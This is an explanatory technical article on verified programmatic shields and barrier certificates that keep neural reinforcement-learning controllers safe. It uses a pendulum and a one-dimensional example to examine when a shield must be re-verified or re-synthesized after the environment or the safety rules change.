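# Re-synthesizing Verified Shields for Neural Controllers After the Environment or the Safety Rules Change

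## What a verified shield is and what its proof assumes

A verified programmatic shield is a short program that runs beside a neural network controller and replaces the network's action whenever that action could lead the controlled system into an unsafe state. It comes with a mathematical proof that the program, when controlling the system by itself, never lets it reach such a state. Shields are needed because of the limits of reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns to control a machine by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. The trained network, called a neural policy, maps the machine's current state to a control action. Neural policies often perform very well, but training does not rule out a bad action in a state the network seldom or never met. Designers can add a penalty for unsafe actions to the reward, but Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues note in *Shields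 for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that this does not guarantee the finished policy will never choose one.

Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, built verified shields for a range of digitally controlled machines. They also claimed that if the machine or the safety rules no longer match those in the proof, a new shield can replace the old one in much less time than it takes to retrain the network. Whether that is right depends on what the proof covers. Their running example, the inverted pendulum, is simple enough to show this in full.

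### The pendulum and its environment

An inverted pendulum is a rod with a weight at its upper end, which a motor has to keep from toppling. Its state s consists of the angle η between the rod and the vertical, and the angular velocity ω. The controller chooses one number, the action a, to push the rod one way or the other. The dynamics are the equations that give the next state from the current state and action, and the constants in them, here the mass m and the length l, are the plant parameters. In textbook mechanics, η changes at the rate ω, and ω changes at the rate (g/l) sin η + a/(ml²), where g is the acceleration due to gravity.

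A digital controller acts at fixed instants, so Zhu and colleagues turn the equations into steps of length t:

s(kt + t) = s(kt) + ṡ(kt) × t

Here k counts the steps and ṡ is the rate of change of the state. The formula is Euler's method, which treats ṡ as constant during each step. They also assume that the action stays constant during each step, and they replace non-polynomial expressions with their Taylor expansions. To third order, for instance, sin η becomes η − η³/6, which is almost exact near the vertical but gives about 0.925 instead of 1 at 90 degrees. Their general model also allows for a disturbance of bounded size. When no equations for the machine are available, they suggest using existing algorithms to infer its dynamics from experiments.

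Two sets of states complete the description. The pendulum starts somewhere in the set of initial states S₀, and it must never enter the set of unsafe states Sᵤ:

S₀: −20° ≤ η ≤ 20° and −20° ≤ ω ≤ 20°

Sᵤ: every state outside −90° < η < 90° and −90° < ω < 90°

Both sets restrict the velocity as well as the angle, so a rod that swings through the vertical at 100 degrees per second counts as unsafe even though it has not fallen. The unsafe states are the safety specification, and the dynamics, the initial states and the unsafe states together form the environment. The proof is about this mathematical description, and it applies to a real rod and motor only as far as the description is correct.

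### The program and its invariant

The obvious course would be to prove that the neural policy itself keeps the pendulum within the limits. Zhu and colleagues found that the leading verifiers for neural networks were ineffective for this, because the proof has to hold over an unlimited time and with complex dynamics. They prove something about a simpler controller instead. An automatic search, which uses the network's actions as a guide, looks for a program of the form θ₁η + θ₂ω, and for the pendulum it produced

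P(η, ω) = −12.05η − 5.87ω

If the rod leans to the right (η > 0) and is still moving to the right (ω > 0), both terms of the program are negative, so the action pushes the rod left, and pushes harder as the lean and speed increase. If the program takes its inputs in radians, a pendulum at the upper limit of both initial ranges receives an action of about −6.3.

A program with two coefficients will not usually perform as well as a neural network, but a shield only needs it to be safe. Zhu and colleagues cite experiments in which a robot under a linear policy could stand up but could not learn to walk efficiently. They hypothesize that a controller can often be linear if it only has to ensure safety, because safety requires less than performance does. This is a hypothesis about typical control problems, not a theorem, and it has to hold again each time the environment changes.

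The proof that P is safe rests on an inductive invariant. This is a set of states that contains every initial state, contains no unsafe state, and is closed under the program: if the system is in the set and P chooses the action, the next state is in the set too. To find one, Zhu and colleagues look for a barrier certificate, a polynomial function E that assigns a number to each state and meets three conditions:

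1. E(s) > 0 for every state s in Sᵤ.
2. E(s) ≤ 0 for every state s in S₀.
3. E(s′) − E(s) ≤ 0 for every step from a state s to a state s′ that the system takes under P.

The invariant is then the set of all states with E(s) ≤ 0. Safety follows by induction. E is zero or negative at the start (condition 2), and a step under the program cannot raise it (condition 3), so E stays zero or negative after every step. Since E is positive at every unsafe state (condition 1), the system never reaches one. This holds for any number of steps, whereas a simulation covers only the runs and duration simulated. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the general purpose of safety certificates, which replace a statement about all possible trajectories with a condition to check at each point of the state space.

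A toy system illustrates the conditions. Its state is a single number x, its dynamics are x′ = x + a, it starts with x between −1 and 1, and every x with |x| ≥ 3 is unsafe. The program a = −0.5x halves x at each step. Let E(x) = x² − 4. E is at most −3 at the initial states and at least 5 at the unsafe states, and each step of the program changes E by 0.25x² − x² = −0.75x², which is never positive. All three conditions hold, and the invariant is the interval from −2 to 2.

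Condition 3 is stronger than the induction needs, since it would be enough that no step leads from a state with E ≤ 0 to a state with E > 0. Certificates for continuous time often require less. *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (2023) gives a form in which the function has to decrease only at the boundary, where its value is zero. This works because a continuous path cannot get out without crossing the boundary, whereas a system that moves in steps can jump over it.

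A failed search for a certificate may mean that the program is unsafe, or only that the proof method is too narrow for it. *Co-Buchi Barrier Certificates for Discrete-time Dynamical Systems* (2023) points out that a safe discrete-time system always has a certificate in principle, because one can let E be 0 on every state the system can reach and 1 everywhere else. But usually nobody can write that function down, and it need not be a polynomial. Zhu and colleagues search among polynomials and use what they call a convex barrier certificate. For hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden jumps, *Exponential-Condition-Based Barrier Certificate Generation for Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems* (2013) gives an example that has no certificate under the convex condition, whatever the unsafe set is.

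### The rule at runtime

The proof concerns the program, and the network may behave quite differently from the program. Zhu and colleagues close this gap while the system is running. At each time step:

1. The current state s goes to the network and to the shield, and the network outputs an action a.
2. The shield uses the dynamics to compute the state s′ to which a would lead.
3. If E(s′) ≤ 0, so that s′ lies in the invariant, the action a goes to the motor unchanged.
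4. If E(s′) > 0, the shield drops a and sends P(s) to the motor instead.

A time step that ends in the fourth way is an intervention. The network and shield together are safe by the same kind of induction as before. Suppose the current state is in the invariant. If the network's action goes through, the next state is in the invariant because the shield has just checked that it will be. If the program's action replaces the network's, the next state is in the invariant because of condition 3. The argument does not depend on how good the network is.

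A shield that checked only whether the next state is unsafe could act too late. A pendulum at 85 degrees that is falling fast has not yet crossed the limit, but perhaps no action can keep it from crossing. Könighofer and colleagues call such states dangerous. Their example is a drone in a grid of buildings. In one cell the drone has not hit anything, but the wind may push it into a wall whichever way it turns. The invariant excludes these states because the program can keep the system inside the invariant from every state in it.

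The drawback is that some interventions are unnecessary. In the toy system, suppose x is 1.5 and the network outputs a = 1. The predicted state is 2.5, where E is 2.25, so the shield intervenes and the program brings x to 0.75. But 2.5 is a safe state, and the program would have returned the system towards zero from there. A different certificate, such as x² − 8, would have allowed the action. How often a shield intervenes therefore depends on which certificate the search found, as well as on the network.

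This scheme uses the model of the dynamics in condition 3, when the solver looks for the proof, and in the second step of the runtime rule, when the shield predicts the next state. Either use can fail without the other. Suppose the motor in the toy system is 1.5 times as strong as the model assumed, so the real dynamics are x′ = x + 1.5a. The program now takes x to 0.25x, and the old certificate still satisfies all three conditions, so the program by itself would remain safe. But if the shield still predicts with the old model, it can allow an unsafe action. If the network outputs a = 2 at x = 0, the shield predicts the state 2, where E is exactly 0, and lets the action pass, but the real next state is 3, which is unsafe.

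### Other kinds of shield

Könighofer and colleagues trace the idea of a shield to earlier work on reactive systems, which respond continually to inputs from their surroundings, and date the first work on shielded reinforcement learning to 2018. They distinguish between pre-shielding, in which the shield gives the learning agent a list of safe actions to choose from, and post-shielding, in which the shield checks the agent's chosen action and replaces it if necessary. The shield of Zhu and colleagues is a post-shield. Much of the literature that Könighofer and colleagues describe deals with environments that have a finite number of states. In these environments, an algorithm can work backwards from the unsafe states to find every dangerous one, in time proportional to the size of the model, and the resulting shield blocks an action only if it could lead to a dangerous or unsafe state. This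 method does not apply directly to a pendulum, which has infinitely many states.

A shield is similar to what control theorists call a safety filter. Wang and colleagues describe a safety filter as having a fallback policy, a monitor that decides whether an action preserves safety, and a scheme for intervening. For the pendulum, the fallback policy is P, and the monitor is the prediction together with the sign of E. Some filters compute the safe action closest to the one the controller proposed, which gives smooth corrections. Filters that switch to the fallback policy, as the pendulum's shield does, can make the machine jerk back and forth if the controller keeps steering towards the boundary. The method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) also switches between a learned policy and a backup policy, and likewise assumes that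 the dynamics are known. *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiong and Jagannathan, 2021) reverses the order by computing verified shields first and using them to constrain the network's training.

### The claim about changed environments

Könighofer and colleagues stress that a shield's guarantees always hold relative to a model of the world. Zhu and colleagues argue that if the model changes, the old guarantee no longer applies as it stands, and they propose making a new one while keeping the network. Their proposal involves four claims, any of which could fail while the others hold.

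1. The search finds a program and a certificate for the changed environment. It may find none because the new environment leaves the system no safe action, and Könighofer and colleagues say that the practical remedy in that case is to lower the safety requirement, if that is possible. It may also find none because linear programs or polynomial certificates are too limited for the new dynamics.

2. The search and the proof are cheap, meaning that together they take much less time than retraining. The size of the advantage depends on how long the network takes to train as well as on how hard the proof is.

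3. The network needs no retraining. As far as safety goes, this follows from the runtime rule. Usefulness is another matter. Zhu and colleagues expect few interventions because the search uses the network as its guide, so that program and network tend to choose similar actions. If the network's habits suit the old environment and not the new one, the shield may intervene so often that the two-coefficient program does most of the driving.

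4. Somebody knows the changed environment, in the form of new equations or a new unsafe set. The abstract by Zhu and colleagues promises safety "even when the network is deployed in unanticipated or previously unobserved environments". The training need not have anticipated the new environment, but the search for a new shield cannot start until someone has written it down. Similar assumptions are common in this field. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) names as a key limitation of existing shields that they take a fixed model of the environment and assume it to be correct. Even among shields that adapt to changes, according to *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), some assume white-box access to the dynamics, that is, access to the equations themselves. The runtime rule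 for the pendulum does not compare the predicted state with the state that follows, so a shield whose model has gone out of date goes on passing and replacing actions as before.

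## Which changes break the proof and which leave it standing

The old shield may still work in the new environment. Each of the three barrier conditions involves a different part of the environment, so the kind of change determines which condition can fail.

### One condition at a time

The unsafe-state condition requires E to be positive at every unsafe state. If a designer declares more states unsafe, the condition can fail only at the added ones. For example, Zhu and colleagues tighten the pendulum's angle limit from 90 to 30 degrees and its angular velocity limit from 90 to 30 degrees per second, as a designer might for a Segway that must not swing far. The old invariant extends beyond the new limits, so they look for a new program with a smaller invariant. They also add unsafe states to their self-driving benchmark by putting an obstacle in the car's way.

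The start-state condition requires E to be zero or negative at every initial state. It can fail if the machine may now start from a wider range of positions, and the induction then has no base case. From a start state outside the invariant, the shield may still switch to the program, but the proof does not cover the states the program reaches from there.

The step condition, that E never rises during a step under the program, is the only one that depends on the dynamics, so a change in mass, length, motor strength or disturbance can make it fail. In the pendulum's equations, extra mass weakens the effect a/(ml²) of each action but does not change gravity's term (g/l) sin η. The following example uses a mass of 1 kg and a length of 1 m, chosen only for the arithmetic, with the program's inputs in radians. Gravity turns the rod outwards with a moment of 9.81 sin η, the program P pushes back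 with 12.05η, and the rod returns to the vertical. At 1.3 kg gravity's moment is 12.75 sin η, which exceeds 12.05η at small angles, so the rod leans further until the two balance at about 33 degrees, and comes to rest there. A certificate whose lowest value is at the vertical now fails, because E would have to rise as the rod moved outwards. The old program still keeps the rod within the 90-degree limit and needs only a different certificate, but it is unsafe under the 30-degree limit.

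All three conditions begin with "for every", so a change that only removes unsafe states, initial states or possible disturbances leaves fewer cases to check and cannot break the proof. After the designer removes unsafe states, however, the shield keeps blocking actions that lead into states now declared safe, because at runtime it compares the predicted state with the invariant, not the unsafe set. The shield remains sound but restricts the network more than necessary until someone finds a larger invariant.

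### A system with one state variable

A system small enough to solve by hand shows how differently a shield can fare. Its state is a single number s, and its dynamics are

s′ = s + 0.1(θs + u)

Here u is the action, 0.1 is the time step, and the plant parameter θ determines how strongly the system drives itself away from zero. The system starts with |s| ≤ 0.5, and every state with |s| ≥ 1.5 is unsafe. Substituting the program u = −3s into the dynamics gives s′ = (0.7 + 0.1θ)s, which is 0.8s when θ = 1.

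The certificate is E(s) = s² − 1, so the invariant is s² ≤ 1. E is at least 1.25 at the unsafe states and at most −0.75 at the initial states, and a step changes it by 0.64s² − s² = −0.36s², which is never positive. A change in the environment can have four outcomes for this shield.

| Outcome | What someone has to establish | Change in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | The old program and the old certificate meet all three conditions | θ = 2.5 |
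| Re-verify | The old program meets them with a different certificate | Unsafe states begin at ±0.8 |
| Re-synthesize | A different program meets them with some certificate | θ = 4 |
| Impossible | From some initial state, every sequence of actions leads to an unsafe state | θ = 4, with u between −1 and 1 |

If θ rises to 2.5, the program and the certificate can stay. The program then takes s to 0.95s, and E changes by −0.0975s², so the step condition still holds. The change does not affect the other two conditions.

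The shield's prediction must change because it also uses θ. If the shield still predicts with θ = 1, the real next state exceeds the predicted one by 0.15s. From s = 1, the network can propose an action whose predicted result is exactly 1, and the system lands at 1.15. If the network keeps doing this, the state rises towards 1/0.85, or about 1.18, but never passes it. The system stays safe only because the unsafe states begin at 1.5, which is above that limit.

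*Parameterized Barrier Functions to Guarantee Safety under Uncertainty* (2023) gives the general pattern for continuous time. If the designer underestimates the uncertainty, the system is only guaranteed to stay in a larger set than intended, as with 1.18 in place of 1. Overestimating the uncertainty keeps the system in a smaller set but makes the control more cautious.

**Re-verify.** If θ is 1 again but the unsafe states begin at |s| = 0.8, the unsafe-state condition fails because the old E is −0.36 at s = 0.8. The program still takes s to 0.8s, so s never leaves the initial range and only the certificate needs replacing. E(s) = s² − 0.36 is at least 0.28 at the unsafe states and at most −0.11 at the initial ones. The step condition still holds because the constant cancels in E(s′) − E(s). Any constant from 0.25 up to, but not including, 0.64 would work, but the choice affects which of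 the network's actions the shield allows. With 0.36 the shield blocks a step to s = 0.7, and with 0.6 it allows that step.

With θ = 4 the program must be re-synthesized, because it now takes s to 1.1s. Starting from 0.5, the state passes 1.5 on the twelfth step, so the program is unsafe and no certificate for it can exist. The program u = −6s takes s to 0.8s again, and the old E proves it safe with the same figures as before. This change therefore requires a new program but keeps the old invariant, the reverse of what happened with the tighter limit.

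If θ = 4 and the motor can only deliver actions between −1 and 1, no controller can keep the system safe from s = 0.5. The program u = −6s would need an action of −3 there. The strongest inward push gives s′ = 1.4s − 0.1, which is smaller than s only if s is below 0.25. Above 0.25, the distance from 0.25 grows by a factor of at least 1.4 at every step, whatever the controller does. Under a constant full push, the state goes from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.74, 0.936, 1.21 and, on the fifth step, 1.59, which is unsafe.

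This argument applies to every controller, whether a program or a neural network, so retraining would not help either. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* defines a control-invariant set as a set in which every state has at least one action that leads to a state in the same set. A shield can exist only if some control-invariant set contains all the initial states and no unsafe states. Here the largest control-invariant set without unsafe states is |s| ≤ 0.25, but the initial states extend to 0.5, so no shield exists.

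Weakening the safety requirement, the usual advice for an infeasible specification, does not help if it means moving the unsafe limit outwards, because the state grows without bound and eventually crosses any limit. A motor that can deliver 2 instead of 1 would help, as would a guarantee that the system starts within 0.25 of zero. Even then the margin is small, because on |s| ≤ 0.25 the only linear program that respects the motor's limits and keeps the state from growing is u = −4s, which just holds the state where it is.

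### How much error a proof can absorb

A controller that only holds the state in place can satisfy all three conditions and still be fragile. In the original system with θ = 3, the program u = −3s gives s′ = s, so E never changes and the proof holds. But if a disturbance pushes the state by 0.001 in the same direction at each step, the state moves from 0.5 to 1.5 in 1,000 steps. *Sufficient Conditions for Robust Safety in Differential Inclusions Using Barrier Functions* (2022) makes the same point for continuous-time systems, where arbitrarily small perturbations can destroy safety.

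The literature therefore defines a stronger notion of safety. Ratschan (2017), in *Converse Theorems for Safety and Barrier Certificates*, calls a system robustly safe if, for some ε > 0, it stays safe even when its rate of change deviates by up to ε from the equations at any moment. Liu (2020), in *Converse Barrier Functions via Lyapunov Functions*, gives the discrete-time version, in which a push of size at most δ is added at each step. In the example, these definitions give a safety margin that can be compared between environments. With θ = 1, repeated pushes of size δ can bring the state arbitrarily close to 5δ but no further, so only pushes larger than 0.3 can bring it to 1.5. With θ = 2.5, the limit is 20δ, so pushes larger than 0.075 are enough. With θ = 3, repeated pushes of any size are enough. The outcome at θ = 2.5 was "keep", but the margin had shrunk to a quarter of its value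 at θ = 1. *A Converse Robust-Safety Theorem for Differential Inclusions* (2022) lets the margin vary from state to state, which suits a machine whose model is good near its normal operating point and poor elsewhere.

Such a margin also covers errors in a parameter. If the true θ exceeds the assumed value of 1 by Δ, each step adds 0.1Δs to the next state, which is at most 0.1Δ inside the invariant s² ≤ 1. The program moves a state at the edge of the invariant from 1 to 0.8, which leaves room for a disturbance of up to 0.2. Δ can therefore be as large as 2, which puts θ at 3, exactly the value at which the program stops shrinking the state. In larger systems, the margin seldom converts so exactly into a bound on the parameter error, because the same error has different effects in different states.

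A designer who knows a bound on the error can build it into the search. *Construction of Parametric Barrier Functions for Dynamical Systems using Interval Analysis* (2015) requires the dynamics to push the state back at the boundary for every permitted value of the disturbance. *Robust Adaptive Discrete-Time Control Barrier Certificate* (2025) treats the parameter as an unknown constant in a known polytope, which in one dimension is an interval. The designer cannot compute the estimation error because the parameter's true value is unknown, so the guarantee depends on the bounds being correct.

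If an error pushes the state out of the invariant, what happens next depends on the dynamics outside it. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) establishes a robustness property under model perturbations. In Liu's summary, the invariant attracts nearby states if the barrier condition also holds in a region around it. The example has this property. With θ = 2.5 and a correct prediction, a shield that keeps using the program brings a state at 1.15 back inside the invariant in three steps. The step condition of Zhu and colleagues helps here because it applies both inside and outside the invariant.

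### When a certificate must exist

In discrete time, every safe program has a certificate, so a complete search over certificates could in principle settle whether a program is safe. Murali, Trivedi and Zamani (2023) build such a certificate from the reachable states in *Co-Büchi Barrier Certificates for Discrete-time Dynamical Systems*, and *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026) also treats the existence of a barrier certificate as necessary and sufficient for safety. But the reachable states are unknown when the search begins.

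In continuous time, *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* states that certificates of its type exist for any safe system, but Ratschan points to known counterexamples for conditions of this type. A system that never moves provides one. It is safe if it starts in a safe state, but a continuous function that is at most zero at the initial states and positive at the unsafe ones must be zero somewhere in between. Under the condition, the function must also strictly decrease over time there, which is impossible because the state never changes. The step condition of Zhu and colleagues avoids this problem because it allows E to stay constant.

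Robustness restores the continuous-time result. Ratschan proves that a barrier certificate exists if the system is robustly safe, the set of safe states is bounded, and the initial and unsafe sets do not touch, even at their edges. The pendulum meets the last two conditions because its limits bound both the angle and the velocity. An earlier result, restated in *Algebraic Proofs of Path Disconnectedness using Time-Dependent Barrier Functions* (2024), reaches the same conclusion but replaces robustness with the requirement that some function strictly increases along the motion everywhere. A balanced pendulum cannot meet that requirement because it has a resting point. *On the Converse Safety Problem for Differential Inclusions* (2022) reviews these and related results and finds none that gives necessary and sufficient conditions without restricting the class of systems.

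Liu's theorem is the closest to the shields of Zhu and colleagues because it covers discrete time. If a system is safe under pushes of size δ, then under mild technical conditions it has a barrier function that proves safety under pushes of any smaller size. This function is smooth, unlike the one built from the reachable set, which jumps from 0 to 1, but it is not guaranteed to be a polynomial, let alone one of degree 4. Liu leaves open whether an algorithm could always compute such a function for a robustly safe system. Ratschan gives a partial answer for continuous time. If a system is robustly safe and its set of safe states is bounded, the states reachable within some finite time are enough to form a robust invariant, but Ratschan's theorem does not give that time in advance.

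After the environment changes, these theorems imply that a program that is safe by a comfortable margin has some certificate, but they don't guarantee that a particular search will find it.

### What a failed search can tell

*Barrier Certificates Revisited* (2013) explains why searches fall short of these theorems. The ideal requirement is that E be zero or negative at every reachable state and positive at every unsafe one. Nobody can check this effectively in general, so practical methods require a stronger condition that a solver can check, and every such condition excludes some safe programs.

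Suppose that the one-dimensional system, with θ = 1 and u = −3s as before, now starts with s between 0 and 1, and that the unsafe states are s ≤ −0.5 and s ≥ 1.5. The program is still safe because it shrinks s towards zero, but no polynomial of degree 2 can prove it. For E(s) = αs² + βs + γ, a step changes E by −0.36αs² − 0.2βs. Close to zero the linear term dominates and is positive on one side, which breaks the step condition unless β = 0. E then depends only on s² and cannot fall as |s| grows, so its value at the unsafe state −0.5 is no higher than at the initial state 1. This contradicts the unsafe-state and start-state conditions, which together require E to be higher at −0.5 than at 1. Adding a cubic term does not help, because it makes the step condition fail for large |s| on one side of zero.

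Degree 4 is enough:

E(s) = 3s⁴ − 8s³ + 6s² − 1.5

The slope of E is 12s(s − 1)², so E never rises as s moves towards zero from either side. E is at most −0.5 at the initial states, and it is 1.19 at s = −0.5 and 0.19 at s = 1.5, so all three conditions hold.

The old program, u = −3s, is still safe, but a degree-2 search fails for it, and a designer could easily misread that failure. If the designer then allows a constant term in the program, the search succeeds for u = −3s + 1, which brings the state to rest at 0.5, in the middle of the safe range, and re-synthesis looks justified. If the designer does not allow a constant term, the failure may seem to justify lowering the safety requirement, which is even less justified than re-synthesis.

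Zhu and colleagues' experiments show the same effect on a larger scale. With invariants of degree 2, their solver found none for the pendulum or the self-driving car within two hours. With degree 4, verification took 22.6 seconds for the pendulum and 24 seconds for the car. But a higher degree is not always better. For a platoon of eight cars, which has 16 state variables, verification took 540.2 seconds with degree 4 and produced no result within two hours with degree 8.

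The solver can fail to prove a property that holds. Zhu and colleagues prove that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares, but some never-negative polynomials in several variables have no such form. *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* calls such numerical methods sensitive and generally unsound, so they can also report success wrongly. The risk is greatest when the margin is thin. At θ = 2.95 in the example, a step changes E by only about −0.01s², and a small rounding error could change the solver's answer.

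The proof can also fail because its step condition is stricter than necessary. Suppose θ = 1 for |s| ≤ 1 and θ = 4 further out. Every step the program takes from inside the invariant stays inside it, so the shield's guarantee holds, but the step condition fails because E rises outside the invariant. Liu requires only that no step leads out of the invariant, which is all the induction needs, and notes that this appears to be weaker than the conditions used in practice. The old certificate passes under Liu's condition.

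Even with the right kind of program, the search method matters. Zhu and colleagues tried to train a linear program directly for a pendulum whose actions had to stay between −1 and 1, but failed despite repeatedly tuning the learning rates and rewards. When they used a neural network as a guide, they quickly found a linear program that met the limit. Had they tried only direct training, they might have concluded that no such program existed.

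A search can fail because the environment is unsafe, because the template is too narrow for the program or the certificate, or because the solver ran out of time or precision. When the algorithm of Zhu and colleagues fails, it tries again with a smaller set of initial states around one that it has not yet covered. If it still fails on a very small set, they consider it quite possible that either the state is unsafe for the neural policy or the template is not expressive enough. The algorithm cannot determine which, and it may keep shrinking the set forever.

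The opposite conclusion requires a proof that no controller could succeed, like the calculation with s′ = 1.4s − 0.1 above. A simulated run that ends in an unsafe state rules out only one program, while this proof must cover every sequence of actions. Some methods can compute the states from which no action sequence is safe, but in 2019 Zhu and colleagues put the limit of one of the main ones, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, at about five dimensions. They also reported that tools that approximate a continuous system by a finite one often took hours on simple systems with four dimensions. Seven of their 15 benchmarks have four or more variables, up to 18 for the oscillator.

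## Building a new shield for the changed environment

If the old program is unsafe in the new environment, only a new program can restore the guarantee. Zhu and colleagues rerun the algorithm that built the original shield, this time with the changed environment but the same neural policy, program template and invariant template. A template is a formula with unknown coefficients. For the pendulum, the program template is θ₁η + θ₂ω, and the invariant template is a polynomial of fixed degree.

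### The algorithm

1. The algorithm picks an initial state that no proof covers yet and draws a box around it. The first box is large enough to take in every initial state.
2. A random search fits the coefficients of a program, using simulated runs that start inside the box.
3. A solver looks for an invariant that contains the initial states in the box, contains no unsafe state and is closed under the program.
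4. If the solver finds none, the algorithm halves the box and goes back to step 2.
5. If the solver finds one, the algorithm stores the program and its invariant. Another solver, Z3, checks whether the stored invariants together contain every initial state. If they miss one, that state becomes the centre of a new box.
6. Once the invariants cover every initial state, the algorithm joins the stored programs into one.

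The random search starts with all the program's coefficients at zero. In each round, it tries a small random shift and its opposite in simulation, then moves the coefficients towards whichever scored better. In each safe state of a simulated run, the program loses the square of the difference between its action and the network's, so a program that outputs −5 where the network outputs −3 loses 4 points. In each unsafe state, it loses a large fixed amount whatever its action. The program controls the system during these runs, so its actions are compared with the network's in the states the program reaches.

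Random search proves nothing by itself. The proof comes from the solver in step 3, which has to establish the three barrier conditions for infinitely many states at once. It does this by rewriting each condition so that a sum of squares, which can never be negative, settles it. Take the one-dimensional system from the previous section with θ = 4, the program u = −6s and the certificate E(s) = s² − 1. Three identities prove it safe:

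E(s) = (s² − 2.25) + 1.25

−E(s) = (0.25 − s²) + 0.75

E(s) − E(s′) = (0.6s)²

At an unsafe state, where |s| ≥ 1.5, the bracket in the first line is never negative, so E is positive. At an initial state, where |s| ≤ 0.5, the bracket in the second line is never negative, so E is negative. The third line is a square, so E never rises. For larger systems, the solver finds the coefficients of E and the squares together by semidefinite programming, a kind of convex optimization with reliable numerical methods.

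This works because the program is already fixed when the solver starts, so the unknown coefficients of E enter the conditions only linearly. If the solver also had to choose the program, the unknown coefficients of E would multiply those of the program, and the problem would no longer be convex. The algorithm therefore guesses a program first and then tries to verify it.

The polynomials can have a high degree even in a small system. With the third-order expansion of sin η, the pendulum's next velocity contains η³, so if E has degree 4, E(s′) can have degree 12. The number of unknowns also grows quickly with the number of state variables. A polynomial of degree 4 has 15 coefficients in two variables and 4,845 in sixteen.

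### Joining the pieces

Suppose the algorithm stores two programs P₁ and P₂ with invariants φ₁ and φ₂. The joined program uses P₁ if the current state is in φ₁, and otherwise P₂ if the state is in φ₂. Zhu and colleagues prove that such an if–else program, with any number of branches, is safe in the environment for which the algorithm built it, and that the union of the invariants is an inductive invariant.

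The joined program keeps the system in the union of φ₁ and φ₂. From a state in φ₁, it acts as P₁ does, so the next state is in φ₁. From a state that is only in φ₂, it acts as P₂ does, so the next state is in φ₂. If that next state is also in φ₁, P₁ takes over, and the system is still in the union. Z3 checked that the union contains all initial states, and the union contains no unsafe state because neither invariant does.

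Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with the Duffing oscillator, a textbook system that behaves like a spring whose pull grows faster than its extension. The first linear program's invariant leaves out some initial states, so the algorithm adds another program for them. The combined program is nonlinear, although each branch is linear. The method may therefore still work in an environment that has become too hard for one linear program. The runtime rule stays the same, except that the shield now checks whether the predicted state lies in any of the invariants.

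The theorem covers runs that begin in an initial state of the new environment. If an engineer swaps shields while the machine is running, its state may be inside the old invariant but outside the new one. For example, if the one-dimensional system is at 0.9 when a new shield with the invariant |s| ≤ 0.6 takes over, the new proof does not apply, even if both shields are correct. The engineer has to swap shields while the state is in the new invariant, or restart the machine from an initial state.

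### What carries over from the old shield

The algorithm keeps the same network and only queries it for its action in a given state. Shi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, point out that this matters when the network is proprietary and belongs to a third party. The machine's owner then cannot retrain the network but can still shield it.

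The templates also carry over, as does any knowledge of which degree worked before, but the old program and invariant do not. For a changed pendulum, the search starts again from 0 and 0 instead of −12.05 and −5.87, and the solver looks for a certificate without using the previous one. Zhu and colleagues mention making new shields "from existing ones" in their discussion of related work, but the published algorithm does not take an existing shield as input.

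It also does not check whether the old program is still safe, so it searches for a new program even if the old one needs only a new certificate or no change. A designer can avoid this by first running only the proof step on the old program.

### The Segway example

Zhu and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on the pendulum with the Segway's tighter limits of 30 degrees and 30 degrees per second. The equations stay the same, and the initial states still reach up to 20 degrees and 20 degrees per second.

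The new limits leave little room for an invariant, which must contain the whole square of initial states and fit inside a square only 1.5 times as wide. The corners of the inner square are 28.3 units from the centre, and the sides of the outer square are 30 units away. If E has degree 2, the invariant is an ellipse, which here would have to be almost a circle. A polynomial of degree 4 allows other shapes.

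They then tested the old network, without retraining it, in 1,000 simulated runs of 5,000 steps each. Without a shield, the system entered the unsafe region in 41 runs. With the new shield, it never did, and the shield intervened in 414 of five million decisions (0.00828 percent).

The result is good, but the change was mild for this network. In 959 of the 1,000 runs, the network kept the pendulum within the new limits by itself, without having been trained to do so. A network that balances a pendulum well tends to keep it near vertical, which also helps it stay within tighter limits. The example therefore does not show how well the method works when the network's learned behaviour is unsuited to the new environment. The simulations also used the same model as the proof, so they could not have revealed an error in that model.

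The number of interventions seems to vary a good deal from one shield to another. Shi and colleagues ran the method of Zhu and colleagues on a pendulum with the same 30-degree limits, again for 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps. They also counted 41 unsafe runs without a shield and none with one, but only 50 interventions. The search is random and can return a different program and certificate each time, which may explain part of the gap. The figure of 0.00828 percent therefore applies to one shield rather than to the method in general.

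### Imitating a network trained for other conditions

The search rewards a program for behaving like the network, even if the network learned its behaviour in an environment that no longer exists. The one-dimensional system shows what can happen. Suppose the network learned to output −3s when θ was 1, and θ is now 4. Copying the network takes s to 1.1s, so the state grows by 10 percent at each step. Let every simulated run start at 0.5, the edge of the initial set. The best-scoring program of the form u = −ks then depends on how long the runs are:

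| Steps in each simulated run | Best-scoring program | Effect of one step | Safe forever? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | u = −3s | s′ = 1.1s | No |
| 20 | u ≈ −3.44s | s′ ≈ 1.06s | No |
| 50 | u ≈ −4.9s | s′ ≈ 0.91s | Yes |

With 10 steps, a perfect copy of the network only brings the state to 1.30, so it avoids the penalty and gets the best possible score. With 20 steps, the penalty rules out the copy, but the best-scoring program is only just safe for the length of the run. Its state reaches 1.49 after 20 steps and an unsafe 1.57 one step later. With 50 steps, letting the state grow slowly lowers the score more than it raises it, because the difference between the program's action and the network's grows with the state. The best program brings the state back towards zero, and the old certificate E(s) = s² − 1 proves it safe.

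The proof step would reject the first two programs, so imitating the network does not endanger soundness, but it can waste search time. Halving the box does not help, because both programs drive every state except zero outwards, and simulated runs that start closer to zero take longer to become unsafe. A designer who saw only failed proofs might conclude that no linear program works, when the remedy is longer simulated runs. If the network had learned to output −6s, copying it would have produced a safe program however long the simulated runs were.

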